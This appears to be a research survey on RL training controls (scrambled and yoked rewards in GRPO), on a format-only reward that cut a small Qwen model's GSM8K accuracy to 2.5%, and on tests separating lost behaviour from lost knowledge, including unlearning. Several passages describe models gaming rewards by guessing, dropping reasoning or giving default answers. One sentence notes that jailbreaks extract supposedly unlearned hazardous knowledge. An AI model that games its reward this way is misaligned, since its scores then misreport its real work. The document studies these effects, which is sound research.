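| Adapter | Correct pairs | 8 |
| Adapter | Scrambled pairs | 10 |
| Adapter | No adapter | 8 |

İşcan had decided in advance to credit the error information only if it beat both the baseline and the placebos by set margins. In the prompt experiment, the system with real error information solved three more problems than the baseline, which had no updates. This met the first margin, although the difference was not statistically significant. But the system solved two fewer problems than the placebo without error content. Without that placebo, the result would have looked like modest support for using the error information.

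The numbers are too small to show that the real and placebo versions work equally well. The two adapters gave different results on only four problems, and the scrambled one did better on three of them. İşcan does not claim that the versions are equivalent and did not run the hidden tests, which the plan called for only after a positive result.

The scrambled adapter shows no sign of the damage that Yin found. The harm may depend on what is scrambled, since İşcan scrambled only the error information and Yin shuffled whole answers. Both studies used scrambled supervised data, so their results don't show how much damage a scrambled reward would do.

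A shuffle can also leave many items with a suitable partner. If 80% of the answers in a training set are refusals and 20% are acceptances, a random shuffle gives a prompt the right kind of decision

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time, even though the reasons may not fit. İşcan avoided the simplest form of this problem by making sure that no error information stayed with its own task. It also helps to include a control with different text. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a model to score edited images, has one control that shuffles written explanations among the images and another that replaces them with plain descriptions. Comparing the two can help separate the effect of mismatched explanations from that of training on text about images.

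### What each control keeps the same

The choice between random, scrambled and yoked rewards matters in GRPO because how many rollouts in a group are rewarded affects the size of the updates. For example, a model might write 16 rollouts for each of two questions and get 14 right on the first and 2 right on the second.

Assigning rewards by fair coin flips would reward about eight rollouts on each question. This tests how much updating alone changes the model, but it does not preserve the number of rewards on each question. Scrambling the rewards within each question would still reward 14 rollouts on the first and two on the second, but those rollouts would be chosen at random. On the first question, rewarded rollouts would have an advantage of about +0.38 and the others about −2.65, exactly as under ground-truth rewards. This control tests whether it matters which rollouts receive the rewards.

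Unlike coin tosses, scrambled ground-truth rewards would also produce no updates on questions that the model always or never solves. But the scrambled copy would soon write different answers from the normally trained copy, and the two would earn increasingly different numbers of rewards.

Yoking prevents that drift by giving the second copy the whole reward history of the first. If the first copy learns to solve the second question and later earns ten rewards on it, the yoked copy also gets ten, even if it has learned nothing. This tests whether it matters that a copy's rewards depend on its own answers. Yoked rewards still tend to be more common on easy questions, because the two copies started out identical and find many of the same questions easy. GRPO removes this information about difficulty by subtracting each question's average reward, but an algorithm that used raw rewards would not.

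Two learners given identical reward sequences do not have the same experience, a point *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* makes about experiments that reward animals for varying their behaviour. An animal in the main group gets no reward when it repeats itself, and this alone can make its behaviour more varied. Its yoked partner can receive rewards while doing the same thing every time. Yoking therefore controls for how often and when rewards arrive, but not for the effect of consistently going unrewarded after a particular response.

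Researchers can also yoke parts of training other than rewards. Schulz describes an experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues in which a passive agent trained on all the data an active agent generated, including its actions, but still failed to learn the task. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents normally receive their own previous message as an input. The yoked version replaces each message with the one from the same point in another episode, drawing every message from that one episode. This removes the connection to the current episode but keeps the series of messages coherent, whereas random messages would lose both.

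Scrambled rewards can also change the updates more than correct ones do. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) studies a version of GRPO that compares each reward with an average over several models' answers to the same question. As a control, the researchers kept the same responses but moved the other models' rewards to different questions before averaging. The scrambled rewards changed the advantages more than correctly matched rewards did and reversed their sign more often, so training discouraged some responses it would normally have encouraged.

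## A format-only reward that lowered accuracy

A format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, but such rewards can also sharply lower accuracy. In June 2026, a researcher published an informal experiment in which a smaller Qwen model learned to use the requested answer format every time, while its accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. The researcher concluded that the reward had destroyed an ability the model already had, though the published data are also consistent with other explanations.

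### Set-up and results

The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 100 steps on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each question got eight sampled responses of up to 512 tokens. The prompt asked the model to solve the problem step by step and put its final answer between answer tags, with 42 as the example. The reward depended only on whether a response used the tags.

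Every 20 steps, the researcher tested the model on 50 questions. The published scores fit eight responses to each question, or 400 in all.

| Training step | Responses in the required format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 6.0% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| 60 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 80 | 100% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.5% |

The number of correct responses fell from 91 to 10, which is too large a drop to blame on the small test. Even if the model's eight attempts at each question always agreed, leaving only 50 independent results, the drop would be more than three standard errors. But the researcher used only one random seed, so we don't know how often this training would have the same effect.

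Two other runs started from the same model. One rewarded any response that contained the correct answer, and the other combined that reward, weighted 0.7, with the format reward, weighted 0.3.

| Reward | Required format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Correct answer only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

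The combined reward taught the model to use the tags in most of its responses and raised accuracy almost as much as the correctness reward did, so the model could learn the format without losing accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the format-only run used different GPUs, which the researcher blames for the three-point difference in starting accuracy.

### What counted as a correct answer

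The researcher uses "honest accuracy" to mean the share of responses whose last number equals the correct answer. This score appears as "strict" in the training logs, although it does not require the answer tags.

To check the scorer, the researcher had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify the final answer in 500 responses, apparently from the untrained model. Claude agreed with 48 of the researcher's 50 hand labels. Going by the answers Claude identified, 140 responses were correct. The last-number rule accepted 128 of these and wrongly accepted five others. A rule that counted only answers inside the tags accepted 44 of the 140, mostly because the untrained model often left the tags out. A rule that looked for the correct number anywhere in the response accepted 135 of the 140 but wrongly accepted 57 others.

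So the last-number rule was the best of the three for ordinary responses. The researcher did not repeat the check on the format-trained model's responses, which may have looked quite different.

### How a format reward can suppress reasoning

A format reward gives a short guess the same reward as a full solution if both are in the right format. GRPO favours one kind of response only if its average reward is higher than another's, so equal rewards alone would not make the full solutions disappear. But guesses can get a higher average reward because they leave fewer chances to get the format wrong. A model writing a long solution may omit the tags or reach the length limit before it gets to them.

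Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are bare guesses, 95% of them with tags, and the other 90% are worked solutions, 36% of them with tags. The average reward is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.36 ≈ 0.42

Compared with this average, the two kinds of response earn

guess: 0.95 − 0.42 = +0.53

worked solution: 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06

The first updates therefore make guesses more common. They also reinforce worked solutions that have tags, so the model could instead learn to add tags to its usual solutions. The outcome depends on how often the model already guesses and how easily it learns to finish a solution with the tags. Some versions of GRPO also average the objective over the tokens in each response, so each token in a rewarded 50-token response gets ten times the weight of a token in a rewarded 500-token response. This further favours guesses because they are shorter.

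This difference may help explain why format rewards can also work well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already gave a readable boxed answer in 78.9% of its responses, so it had less to gain from guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, a format-only reward improved MATH-500 performance by about 29%. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that a format-only reward matched a correctness reward for about 15 steps, after which accuracy hardly improved.

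*FrameThinker* (2025) reports the same incentive to guess in a model trained to answer questions about long videos by choosing frames to examine. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to avoid examining more frames, because a random guess reliably earned the format reward while a badly formatted request for frames could earn nothing. The researchers dropped the format reward.

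Verma's more general explanation is that a model learns whichever part of a reward it is able to earn. This explains why Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned the format so fast. But in Verma's illustration, accuracy starts near zero and stays there, whereas this model started at 22.8%, so training must also have made its correct answers rarer.

Before training, tagged responses were about as accurate as responses overall. In a later test of the same untrained model, 41.7% of responses had tags and 10.0% had a correct answer inside the tags, so about 24% of tagged responses were correct, compared with a last-number score of 26.5% for all responses. If training had only made the model produce more of its typical tagged responses, accuracy would have stayed near 24%. Training must therefore have favoured an unusually inaccurate kind of tagged response or changed what the model wrote.

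Bare guesses could be that kind of response. In the example above, if 3% of guesses and 30% of worked solutions are correct, about 24% of the tagged responses are correct, as in the real data. The proportions are invented, but they show that a small share of guesses can go unnoticed in the starting scores and still come to dominate during training.

The researcher also points out that once nearly every response earns the format reward, the rewards within most groups are equal and the model gets almost no updates. At most about 23% of groups would have had mixed rewards at step 20, and at most about 2% at step 40. This can explain why accuracy did not recover, but not why it fell, because accuracy lost almost 17 of the 20 points in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning the format.

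### Other models that stopped reasoning

The researcher published no sample responses or response lengths from the format-only run, so readers can't check directly whether the model stopped showing its working. Models did stop showing their working in other experiments.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem whose answer was 40. The model could earn the reward for a correct answer by writing 40 in a box with no explanation. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 within 58 steps, mostly in the first 20. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC.

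This is good evidence that rewarding a bare answer can suppress reasoning and lower accuracy on other questions, but how often this happens is less clear. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of ten hard problems, and seven copies learned to answer theirs. Of those seven, four ended with a higher MATH-500 score than the starting model and three with a lower one.

A model that stops reasoning does not always earn less reward. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model was trained to predict which of two research ideas would work better and was rewarded for the right answer and the right format. After about 23,000 steps, its responses became very long and its rewards dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, and the rewards returned to their earlier level. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective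 Tasks* (2026) describes a similar change after about 70 steps, when a model began guessing labels without reasoning first and earned at least as much reward. Written reasoning may help little on tasks like these. Arithmetic word problems usually need several steps, so a small model is likely to lose more by skipping them.

A format reward can also hurt when the training still rewards correct answers. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent to search for information and answer questions over several rounds. Adding a penalty for incorrect tags made it learn faster at first. But on tasks that each combined two questions, its final exact-match score was 0.466 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.709 for an agent rewarded only for its answers. Its responses were also shorter, with an average peak of 514.9 tokens instead of 640. The penalty also ended the round, so the agent may have lost chances to explore.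 These figures do not show that either agent became worse than the starting model.

Shao and colleagues used the most similar reward, a format-only reward that lowered the scores of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-SFT. The OLMo model improved instead when responses containing code received no reward, so a format reward can lower accuracy by reinforcing a poor method, in this case writing code, as well as by removing reasoning.

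### Explanations for the fall

Each explanation for the fall to 2.5% predicts something different about the missing responses.

| Explanation | What the responses would look like |
|---|---|
| Dropped reasoning | Short responses with little or no working, and answers that vary with the question but are usually wrong |
| Default answer | The same number, or filler text, between the tags whatever the question, possibly after sound working |
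| Extractor fault | The correct answer between the tags, followed by another number |
| Real loss | Full attempts at a solution with many more mistakes than before, or incoherent text |

The speed of the drop in accuracy and the incentive to guess are both consistent with the model having stopped reasoning before it answered. If so, this would be easy to see in a record of response lengths, since responses should get shorter before accuracy falls or as it falls.

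A default answer would satisfy the format reward equally well. The number 42 is a likely candidate because the prompt used it as the example. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B gave a default answer after training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. In one response, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Every rollout earned the full reward because they all agreed on 0.

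The scores rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the model always gave the same number. It would then have gotten all eight attempts at each question right or all eight wrong, so the total number of correct responses would be a multiple of eight, but at step 100 the total was 10. The model could still have given the same answer most of the time.

The last-number rule could miss correct answers if the model wrote more text after the closing tag. If the model's real accuracy had not changed, the rule would have to miss about nine in ten correct answers, compared with one in 12 in the earlier check, and the model would have to add a misleading number almost every time. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that extraction can at least reverse the apparent direction of a result. When small models reviewed their own answers, cut-off responses made the review look harmful, and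 fixing the cut-offs made it look helpful. The answers themselves barely changed in either case.

The researcher attributes the drop in accuracy to a real loss of ability. The combined reward provides some evidence against this, because the copy trained on it for the same number of steps became more accurate. Still, the two rewards produced different updates, and those from the format reward could have done more damage. The researcher also tested the format-trained copy only by random sampling. When the untrained model always chose the most likely next token, it got 46% of answers right according to Claude, compared with 26.5% with sampling. The format-trained copy might also have done better that way.

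Requiring a format can also make a problem harder, even without training. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six open models on three reasoning benchmarks. Their average accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers and 57.3% when the prompt asked for structured output, counting correct answers even if the format was wrong. When software forced the models to follow the format, accuracy was 55.7%. A drop of four to six points is far too small to explain the fall under the format-only reward, and the starting model's prompt already asked for tags.

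More demanding formats may lower small models' accuracy more. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO followed one structured template 99.5% of the time but got no exact matches on any of three test sets. With an answer-only template, it followed the format every time and scored between 23.9% and 36.7%. The June experiment used a pair of tags, which is closer to the answer-only template, so the format itself probably wasn't too hard for the model.

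The most likely explanation is therefore that the model dropped its reasoning, and perhaps also fell back on a default answer, but the researcher would need to publish the responses to confirm this. A random-reward run would also help separate the effect of rewarding the format from the effect of updating the model without information about correctness. Random rewards alone caused a large fall in GSM8K accuracy in the OLMo 3 model that Clay and colleagues trained.

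## Telling a lost behaviour from lost knowledge

A drop in accuracy on the usual test, such as the fall from 22.8% to 2.5% under the format-only reward, doesn't show whether a model has lost knowledge or only a behaviour. The model has lost a behaviour if it no longer gives the right answer under the usual prompt and scorer, but researchers can still recover that answer from it. It has lost knowledge if no test can recover the answer without supplying it.

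Researchers have six main tests for telling a lost behaviour from lost knowledge, described here roughly in order of the resources they require. All of them need the starting model's result under the same conditions, because a better prompt or more attempts would raise that model's score too.

### Rescoring saved responses

The easiest test is to rescore saved responses with a more lenient answer extractor, as Lyu did. If the score returns to its earlier level, the model still gets the answers right and has only changed how it presents them.

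A lenient extractor can also accept numbers that the model did not give as its answer, as happened in the scorer check for the format-only experiment. Researchers can measure how much of the lenient score comes from luck by scoring the same responses against the answers to other questions, where any match is accidental.

Rescoring can recover only what the model wrote. A model that now guesses instead of working through problems will score badly with any extractor.

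### Supplying examples or an opening

Researchers can also try to restore the format or the reasoning. They put solved examples in the prompt, or write the first words of the response, such as "Let's work through this step by step", and let the model continue. If accuracy recovers, the model still has the ability but has stopped using it unprompted.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite a 2024 study in which a different prompt restored capabilities that language models had seemed to lose. Similar evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as how to build a weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite a case where changing the question format was enough to bring the information back. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative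 Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's learned approach to a task depends largely on the first few tokens of its response. If so, supplying those tokens could restore much of the lost accuracy.

This test can mislead in both directions. Examples may teach a method the model never knew, and an opening may give away part of the solution. Examples can also fail to help a model that still has the skill. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, found that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct needed five solved examples to do well on GSM8K. After three epochs of supervised training on other maths solutions, its GSM8K score with examples fell from 80% to 56%, while its score on the harder MATH-500 rose from 35% to 42%. They suggest that the training damaged the model's ability to use examples.

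### Repeated attempts

To calculate pass@k, researchers sample k answers to each question and count the questions with at least one correct answer. If a model's single-attempt accuracy has fallen but its pass@k is still close to the starting model's, training has probably made correct answers rarer without removing them.

Other researchers have used pass@k to show that a model had an ability before reinforcement learning. Rajani and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which models could already produce the correct solutions before training if they had enough attempts. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. A lower pass@k does not prove a loss of knowledge, because a model that has become less varied may give the same answer every time, so extra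 attempts don't help.

A high pass@k can come from guessing. If each guess is right with probability g, then

pass@k from guessing = 1 − (1 − g)^k

With four options and 16 attempts, this is

1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 99%

A model that knows nothing about the subject would therefore look almost perfect. Guessing also raises pass@k when answers are numbers. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, pass@16 is about 15% and pass@256 is about 92%.

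A simple correction assumes that the model can produce the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest. If G is the pass@k from guessing, then

s = (observed pass@k − G) / (1 − G)

Checking whether at least one of 16 answers is right works poorly on questions with four options, because a model guessing at random would already score about 99%. Counting how many of the 16 answers to each question are right is more useful, because a model guessing at random would get nine or more right on fewer than 1% of questions.

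Models do not guess evenly, however. One that always answers B would have a pass@16 of about 25%, compared with 99% for even guessing. Here too, scoring the responses against the answers to other questions gives a better baseline, because it accounts for how often the model picks each option.

### Probabilities of the answer options

Researchers can calculate the probability a model gives each option in multiple-choice questions without having it write a response. If the right option is the most probable one more often than expected by chance, the model retains some relevant information.

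Palit and colleagues trained a small network to store facts. When they then taught it new ones, its recall of some old facts collapsed. When recall was lowest, most of the correct old answers still ranked first among the possible answers for their group. The network failed to give them because the new answers had become more likely than any of the old ones.

This test is easier than answering without options, so a good result may reflect only partial knowledge. Short or common options can also have high probabilities whatever the question. Researchers can check for this by calculating the probabilities again without the question. A poor result is weak evidence that a model can't solve problems that need several steps, because it may be able to solve them by writing out the steps but not rank the answers immediately.

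### Linear probes

Researchers can also train a linear probe, like the one for parts of speech, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer. Palit and colleagues cite several studies in which probes solved old tasks that the network itself no longer solved.

This kind of probe needs a control task too, and even a sound result does not show that the model can use the information.

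Probes can also miss information that the model still has. Deeb and Roger discuss RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on harmful prompts. Probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the information.

### Brief retraining

The most resource-intensive test is to retrain the model on some of the questions it now gets wrong and test it on others. The retraining must not teach the answers to the test questions. Invented birthdays work well because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. If accuracy on the test questions recovers, the retraining has probably made existing knowledge accessible again.

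Suitable questions are harder to find for a skill, because practising some arithmetic problems can teach a method that solves the others. Deeb and Roger give this as the reason their version of the test does not cover capabilities such as coding. Researchers studying mathematics therefore need to give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill.

### What recovery can prove

If a lost behaviour returns under these tests, the model still had the knowledge, provided that a model that never had it does not perform equally well. The knowledge may remain even if the behaviour does not return, because the tests may have failed to detect it.

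In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a safety test. Training on ten examples that changed the model's stated identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. The score may have recovered because the original safety training survived, but ten refusals may also be enough to teach a model to refuse for the first time. Training a model without safety training on the same ten refusals would help show which explanation is right.

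A failure to find knowledge in a model is more informative if researchers have hidden some knowledge in another copy of the model and checked that their tests find it. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birthdays. They taught the birthdays to a model by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. They caution that retraining might still fail if each fact were hidden in a different place.

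### Facts that survive unlearning

Deeb and Roger define removal by what the weights would look like if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had fully removed that fact, the weights would give no clue as to whether the year was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information. Mutual information is hard to measure directly, so Deeb and Roger used retraining to estimate how much information remained.

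They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, covering historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge. They then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions, tested it on 157 others, and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was above 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. This is strong evidence that the methods had mostly hidden the facts. Correcting for guessing would lower the figure somewhat. For example, if the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would reduce it to about 83%.

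The results were different for birthdays the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a recovery rate that low may mean almost no recovery. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Knowledge from a late stage of training may therefore be easier to lose than knowledge from pretraining.

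### Forgetting that later training can reverse

Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that is not caused by lost knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

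At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, accuracy was nearly 100% for the checkpoint at step 150 and still 96% for the one at the end of training on the new people. The recovery is more impressive because these figures require the whole answer to be right, while the fall to 10% is in the accuracy of the answer's first token.

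Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early updates mainly undid the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the task. They locate much of this change in the bottom layers. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

In later work, Palit and colleagues found that a model could recover old facts without seeing them again. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from one of those lists. The model's recall of facts about the group that used the other list collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

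The researchers traced the collapse to a shift that affected all of those old facts in the same direction. Subtracting this shift from the model's outputs removed the collapse but left the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact. The same model can therefore have some knowledge that is hidden and some that is gradually being lost.

They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Removing the largest component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit used no answers to the old questions, so the model could not have relearned the facts from it. Without the edit, the model recovered old facts during training only when the new facts were arbitrary, and not when they were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer.

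### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

The retraining and recovery experiments above used supervised training or unlearning. Research on reinforcement learning has mostly measured how much performance a model loses on other tasks, without testing whether the model still has the knowledge.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or supervised learning. When the two methods did similarly well on the new task, GRPO barely changed performance on unrelated tests, while supervised learning lowered it.

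Forgetting tracked how far the model had moved from the starting model on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions from the new task:

KL = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y before training and π(y) is its probability afterwards. If a model starts with a 50% chance of using each of two methods and training changes the chances to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51.

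A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the small experiment, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The distance therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

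Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference between the two methods in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute it to the fact that reinforcement learning trains on the current model's responses. Supervised training on correct responses from the starting model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, but generating new responses at the start of each epoch substantially reduced it. They averaged the drops in performance over several tests, which can hide a large drop on one of them.

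*Scalpel vs. Hammer* gives scores for individual tests. Rajani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After GRPO | After one epoch of supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 59% | 57% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| IFEval (following all instructions in a prompt) | 68% | 47% | 22% |

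GRPO lowered scores on the two knowledge tests by only one and three points, but lowered the instruction-following score by 21. This larger loss could be behavioural, because GRPO had trained the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate tags, and the extra text might break instructions about length or wording. The comparison with supervised training is less certain because that training used a learning rate about 50 times higher.

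Reinforcement learning does not always preserve earlier abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on a series of recent tasks and found substantial forgetting. They argue that a model's distance from its previous version, measured on the current task, predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. Penalising that distance did not reduce forgetting in their experiments. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, also report that open reasoning models became worse at perception and at staying faithful to their source material.

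The distance measure has had mixed results in supervised training too. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater distance went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six results, so this is weak evidence against the measure. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour, but it assumes a training target that explicitly includes that behaviour.

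Models can also appear to forget problems from the same training set. Qin and colleagues rechecked problems that a model had previously solved in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 reviews, or about 21%, the model gave both right and wrong answers. Some of this may be chance, since a model with a constant 97% chance of solving a problem will make at least one mistake in eight attempts about 22% of the time.

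If accuracy falls sharply after a short run with ground-truth rewards, these studies make a behavioural explanation somewhat more likely, because losses on knowledge tests were usually small and a fall of tens of points would be unusual. But the studies measured ordinary test scores, so their results don't show what share of any loss was behavioural.

They are also less informative about control rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning moves a model to the closest version of itself that always earns the reward. For a format reward, that version would keep the original model's well-formatted responses and drop the rest. In the format-only experiment, it would have scored about 24%, but the trained model scored 2.5%. Under random rewards, every version earns the same on average, so the closest one is the starting model itself, but individual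 runs can still drift far from it. So even if correct rewards cause little forgetting, format or random rewards may cause more.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has learned where some invented people work and where their employers are based. A test has 400 questions about which city a person's employer is in, so the model has to recall the employer and then its city. The answers are spread evenly over 50 cities. The model scores 60% before reinforcement learning and 10% after.

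The table gives invented results for three possible causes. It also includes a model that never learned the facts.

| Test | Starting model | Format failure | Dropped reasoning | Real loss | Never learned the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt and scorer | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Lenient rescoring | 61% | 59% | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| Opening: "First, recall where this person works." | 64% | 61% | 57% | 11% | 2% |
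| pass@16 | 82% | 80% | 49% | 33% | 28% |
| Right city ranked first of four | 78% | 76% | 45% | 31% | 25% |
| Retraining on other people and employers | 70% | 68% | 66% | 12% | 3% |

(All rows except the first use lenient scoring.)

After a format failure, rescoring the saved responses recovers almost all the lost accuracy, and the researchers hardly need the other tests. If the model has dropped its reasoning, rescoring does not help, because the responses contain wrong guesses. The supplied opening restores accuracy to 57% without giving any facts about the person, so the model must still store most of the employers and cities.

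When knowledge is lost, scores stay low on every test. The pass@16 of 33% is only slightly above the 28% expected from guessing among 50 cities. After correcting for guessing, the model can produce the answer to about 7% of the questions, compared with 75% for the starting model. Retraining raises accuracy to only 12%, but that is above the 3% for the model that never learned the facts, so a little knowledge probably remains. The rest may be gone, or may be hidden in a way that these tests cannot detect.

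Real results may fall between these cases. If rescoring raised the score to 25%, the opening raised it to 45%, and retraining raised it to 50%, the format and the missing reasoning would each explain part of the fall. The starting model scores 70% after the same retraining, so the remaining 20-point gap might be due to lost knowledge.
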